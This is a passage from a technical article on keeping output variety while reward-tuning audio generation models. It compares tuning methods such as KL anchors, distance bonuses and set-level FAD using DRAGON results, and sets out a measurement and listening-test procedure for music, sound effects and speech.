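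The plotted reward should come from an evaluator that was not used in training. In Kang and colleagues' test with a limited number of reward queries, SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap had almost the same aesthetic score. But on ImageReward, a preference model that neither method trained on, SEIKO-Bootstrap scored −1.69 and SQDF-Bootstrap scored 1.14. The variety score should use an independent encoder for the same reason.

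### DRAGON's models on one chart

Only DRAGON's published results allow even a rough version of this comparison for audio. Bai and colleagues report every model's predicted aesthetics score and Vendi score on the same 2,185 prompts. On their aesthetics scale, zero is the average human rating in the predictor's training data, and one is one standard deviation above that average.

| Reward used in tuning | Predicted aesthetics | Vendi score | Beaten on both measures by |
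|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.187 | 12.23 | The caption, user-prompt and alternating models |
| Aesthetics, with DPO | 0.638 | 9.65 | None |
| Aesthetics, with KTO | 0.619 | 10.78 | None |
| Per-song FAD, diffusion system's encoder | 0.562 | 7.06 | Both aesthetics models |
| Dataset FAD to training captions | 0.399 | 12.48 | None |
| Dataset FAD to user-written prompts | 0.258 | 13.04 | None |
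| Aesthetics and Vendi, alternating | 0.222 | 13.62 | None |
| Vendi only | −0.328 | 17.23 | None |

The six unbeaten models stay unbeaten when the paper's other models are added to the comparison. Being unbeaten is a weak requirement, since the Vendi-only model meets it even though its clips are distorted. It still rules out some models, such as the per-song FAD model, which scores lower than the KTO aesthetics model on both measures.

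The caption model is the most interesting because it improved on the base model in both predicted aesthetics (from 0.187 to 0.399) and Vendi score (by 2%), using a reward that needs no recordings or human ratings. That reward is the distance between the CLAP embeddings of a batch of generated clips and those of the training captions. Bai and colleagues train on it as they do on the Vendi score, by swapping clips in and out of the batch to improve its score.

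Other models with similar predicted aesthetics were less varied. Tuning on the CLAP score gave an aesthetics score of 0.415 and a Vendi score of only 9.51. Bai and colleagues also used the same captions and encoder in a per-song reward, which scores each clip separately, and that model scored 0.541 for aesthetics but only 9.27 for Vendi. The comparison isn't equal because the per-song model gained more reward. Still, its lower variety fits the idea that scoring a whole set helps preserve variety, because dataset FAD depends partly on the set's spread.

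A tuned model should also do better than alternating between two existing models. If a service sent half its prompts to the base model and half to the KTO aesthetics model, the average predicted aesthetics would be 0.403. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, so the Vendi score would be at least about 11.5. The caption model's 12.48 is above that minimum, but the mixture's actual score could be higher.

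### Why the chart is weak evidence

Bai and colleagues report one training run per setting, all with the same anchor strength, $\beta = 5000$. Their results therefore don't show how each method would perform at other strengths or how much results differ between runs. When they drew 1,000 random sets of 40 prompts, the caption model was more varied than the base model in only 58.3% of them, compared with 93.2% for the user-prompt model and 83.1% for the alternating one. This is weak evidence that the caption model gained variety across prompts, so the safer conclusion is that it kept the variety it had.

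CLAP is also part of both measures. The aesthetics predictor is a small regression model on top of CLAP embeddings, the Vendi score compares CLAP embeddings, and the caption reward uses them too. If CLAP's embeddings don't capture a fault, training won't penalize it and neither axis of the chart will show it. The available check with another encoder is encouraging but incomplete. The caption model's dataset FAD against held-out tracks fell from 7.47 to 6.14 with the diffusion system's own encoder, but rose from 0.107 to 0.134 with CLAP's audio embeddings.

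The Vendi scores also measure variety only across prompts.

Nobody tested the caption model on listeners, but Bai and colleagues' listening test of two other models shows that the predictor's scores can be misleading. Twenty-one people each compared 20 pairs of clips for each model. They preferred the KTO aesthetics model to the base model in 60.2% of comparisons, and the per-song FAD model to the base model in 61.0%. Listeners therefore rated the two about equally, but the predictor's scores favored the aesthetics model, which beat the base model on 85.2% of prompts, compared with 78.3% for the per-song FAD model. Training on the predictor had probably inflated the aesthetics model's score.

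The same test shows that listeners can tell little about variety from single clips. The per-song FAD model did as well with listeners as any model tested, even though its Vendi score was 42% below the base model's, the largest loss in the table. Much as in the piano study, people judged single five-second excerpts, so they couldn't hear that the tracks had become more alike.

### A procedure for tuning a model

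A developer should start by measuring the base model. A hundred prompts with 8 to 16 clips each would be a reasonable test set, and even at 16 clips it would need only 1,600 generations, fewer than DRAGON's evaluation. These numbers are a judgement, but more clips per prompt make it less likely that a style is missed. If a style makes up 10% of the base model's output for a prompt, 8 clips will miss it 43% of the time and 16 clips will miss it 19% of the time. Some of the prompts should be loose, such as "relaxing background music".

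The developer should record the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score for each prompt, as well as a Vendi score across prompts using one clip from each. Repeating the measurement with new starting noises shows how much the scores vary by chance. Every later test should use the same noises, guidance scale and number of denoising steps. In Bai and colleagues' results, for example, cutting the base model's sampling from 40 steps to 10 lowered its Vendi score from 12.23 to 8.70, a larger drop than tuning on aesthetics caused.

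Training should start with an anchor to the base model. Gupta and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because they found that it had little practical benefit, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that training on a model's own samples keeps it close to the base model anyway. But they mainly report reward, and for diversity they offer example images, not scores. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity at equal reward in their image experiments and found that a stronger penalty preserved more of it, which is good evidence for using an anchor with images. In audio, the best support comes from speech, where methods without an anchor made the sound noisier, but that study didn't measure variety.

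A sensible first sweep covers three anchor strengths, each ten times the last, because the best weight differed so much between the two image models. If the trainer uses GRPO, the developer can also remove the division by the standard deviation, which slightly increased diversity for images with no drawback.

If variety still falls too far at the reward the developer needs, the next method to add depends on which kind of variety is falling. If clips from the same prompt are becoming too similar, the natural choice is a capped distance bonus within each group. If clips from different prompts are becoming too similar, it is a set-level reward, which gives a whole batch of clips a single score, as the caption-based FAD does, or an additional reward that depends on the prompt. Results from image models and MusicLM support the bonus, and results from DRAGON support the set-level reward. These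 choices follow from how the methods work, but nobody has tested them as a rule.

During training, the developer should track measures that the training doesn't use, including a second quality predictor, a variety score from a second encoder, and the diffusion loss on held-out recordings. The case for a second quality predictor is strong because Kang and colleagues' images and DRAGON's listening test both show that the score used for training can overstate quality. The diffusion loss gave warning of reward hacking in images and video, but we can only guess whether it would do so for audio.

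The developer should decide how much variety to give up before seeing any rewards, because a limit is easy to relax once the scores look good. The amount is a judgement, and mean distance alone can understate the loss. Suppose eight clips are all equally far apart, and tuning leaves only four different clips, each appearing twice. Only 4 of the 28 pairs are identical, so the mean distance falls by 14%, which a 20% limit would allow. If the original clips had zero similarity, the Vendi score would fall from 8 to 4, so it is safer to set a limit for both scores. When either score crosses its limit, training stops and the developer returns to the last checkpoint within both limits.

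The last step is blind listening to single clips and to sets of clips. Comparing pairs of single clips shows whether the tuning improved the sound. With DRAGON's 420 comparisons per model, a 60% win rate was clearly above chance, with a lower confidence bound of about 56%, but a 55% win rate would have been only about two standard errors above an even split.

Listeners can compare a set of four clips from the tuned model with a set of four from the base model, all generated from one prompt. With ten-second excerpts, each comparison takes 80 seconds. Listeners should say which set is more varied and which they would rather choose from, since a set may seem more varied only because it includes a burst of static. Some sets should contain one clip from each of several prompts, to reveal whether the model's outputs sound alike across prompts. Jena and colleagues showed that people can judge diversity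 from sets of images, but the exact format for audio is a judgement call.

### The methods side by side

The table below covers the main options. "None" in the audio evidence column means the studies covered here tested the method only on other kinds of data.

| Method | Data needed | Extra compute | Variety it protects | Best audio evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Prompts only | One pass through the frozen base model per training step, plus a sweep of $\beta$ | Both kinds, in the base model's proportions | Better speech quality than without an anchor; variety unmeasured | Collapse if weak, little gain in reward if strong |
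| Diffusion loss on real data | Captioned recordings, or clips from the base model | One extra loss per step | The range of the data, mostly across prompts | None | Returns to the faults of the recordings |
| Distance bonus | Prompts and an audio encoder | One encoder pass over each group | Within prompts | MusicLM, tuned to imitate its guided version | Static, glitches or clips that ignore the prompt |
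| Set-level FAD | Captions or recordings | Two clips per prompt and repeated scoring of the set | Across prompts | Bai and colleagues' caption model | Gains that appear with only one encoder |
| Vendi reward | Prompts and an audio encoder | As for set-level FAD | Across prompts, unless computed for each prompt | Bai and colleagues' alternating model | Distortion and a weaker match to the prompt |
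| Discriminator | Real music | Training a second network | Across prompts | A chord model, which is symbolic | One network outpaces the other |
| AIG | Base weights | Up to double at generation | Within prompts | None | Cannot finish styles the tuned model has lost |
| Earlier checkpoint | Saved weights | None | Both kinds | A piano model, which is symbolic | Gives up later gains in quality |
| Lower guidance | None | None, or less than before | Within prompts | None measured | Rougher sound and a weaker match to the prompt |

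A developer who has already tuned a model should first try the methods at the bottom of the table. Lower guidance, earlier checkpoints and AIG need no training, and the first two take an afternoon to test. For a new run, the KL penalty is the simplest method to try first because it needs no new data. The discriminator was tested in the cleanest experiment, but that experiment used chords, and an audio version would take the most work to build.

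### Music, sound effects and speech

Music is the most open of the three tasks and needs both kinds of protection. For a team without many licensed recordings, an anchor with a caption-based set reward is a reasonable first combination. If the same prompt still produces similar tracks, the team can add a distance bonus for each prompt. For that bonus, an encoder trained without captions, like the one in the MusicLM study, should detect a repeated melody better than CLAP. The listening test should use excerpts from different points in the tracks, since a model may vary its introductions but reuse one chorus.

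The right amount of variety in sound effects depends on the prompt. "Explosion" allows many kinds of sound, while footsteps on gravel need only small differences. A single variety target would suit neither, so it is better to compare each prompt's variety score with its score under the base model. The trainer should give the bonus only to clips that contain the requested sound, which an audio language model can check, as in *Resonate*. CLAP distance is probably good enough for explosions, but it may not capture the difference between two footsteps, so the developer should also compare their loudness curves and spectra. Listening tests are quick for short effects, since two sets of eight two-second clips take 32 seconds to play.

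For speech, basing a bonus on a general audio embedding would be risky, since a model could increase the bonus by changing the speaker or adding room noise. If a bonus is needed, it should be based on pitch curves and word timings and given only to clips that a speech recogniser transcribes correctly. None of the speech studies covered here tested such a bonus, so an anchor with early stopping is the more cautious choice.

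An audiobook needs a different test because its listeners hear thousands of sentences in a row, almost never the same one twice. A narrator that ends every sentence with the same falling pitch would pass a test of repeated takes if the rest of each take varied, so the developer should also compare the pitch and timing of different sentences from the same passage.
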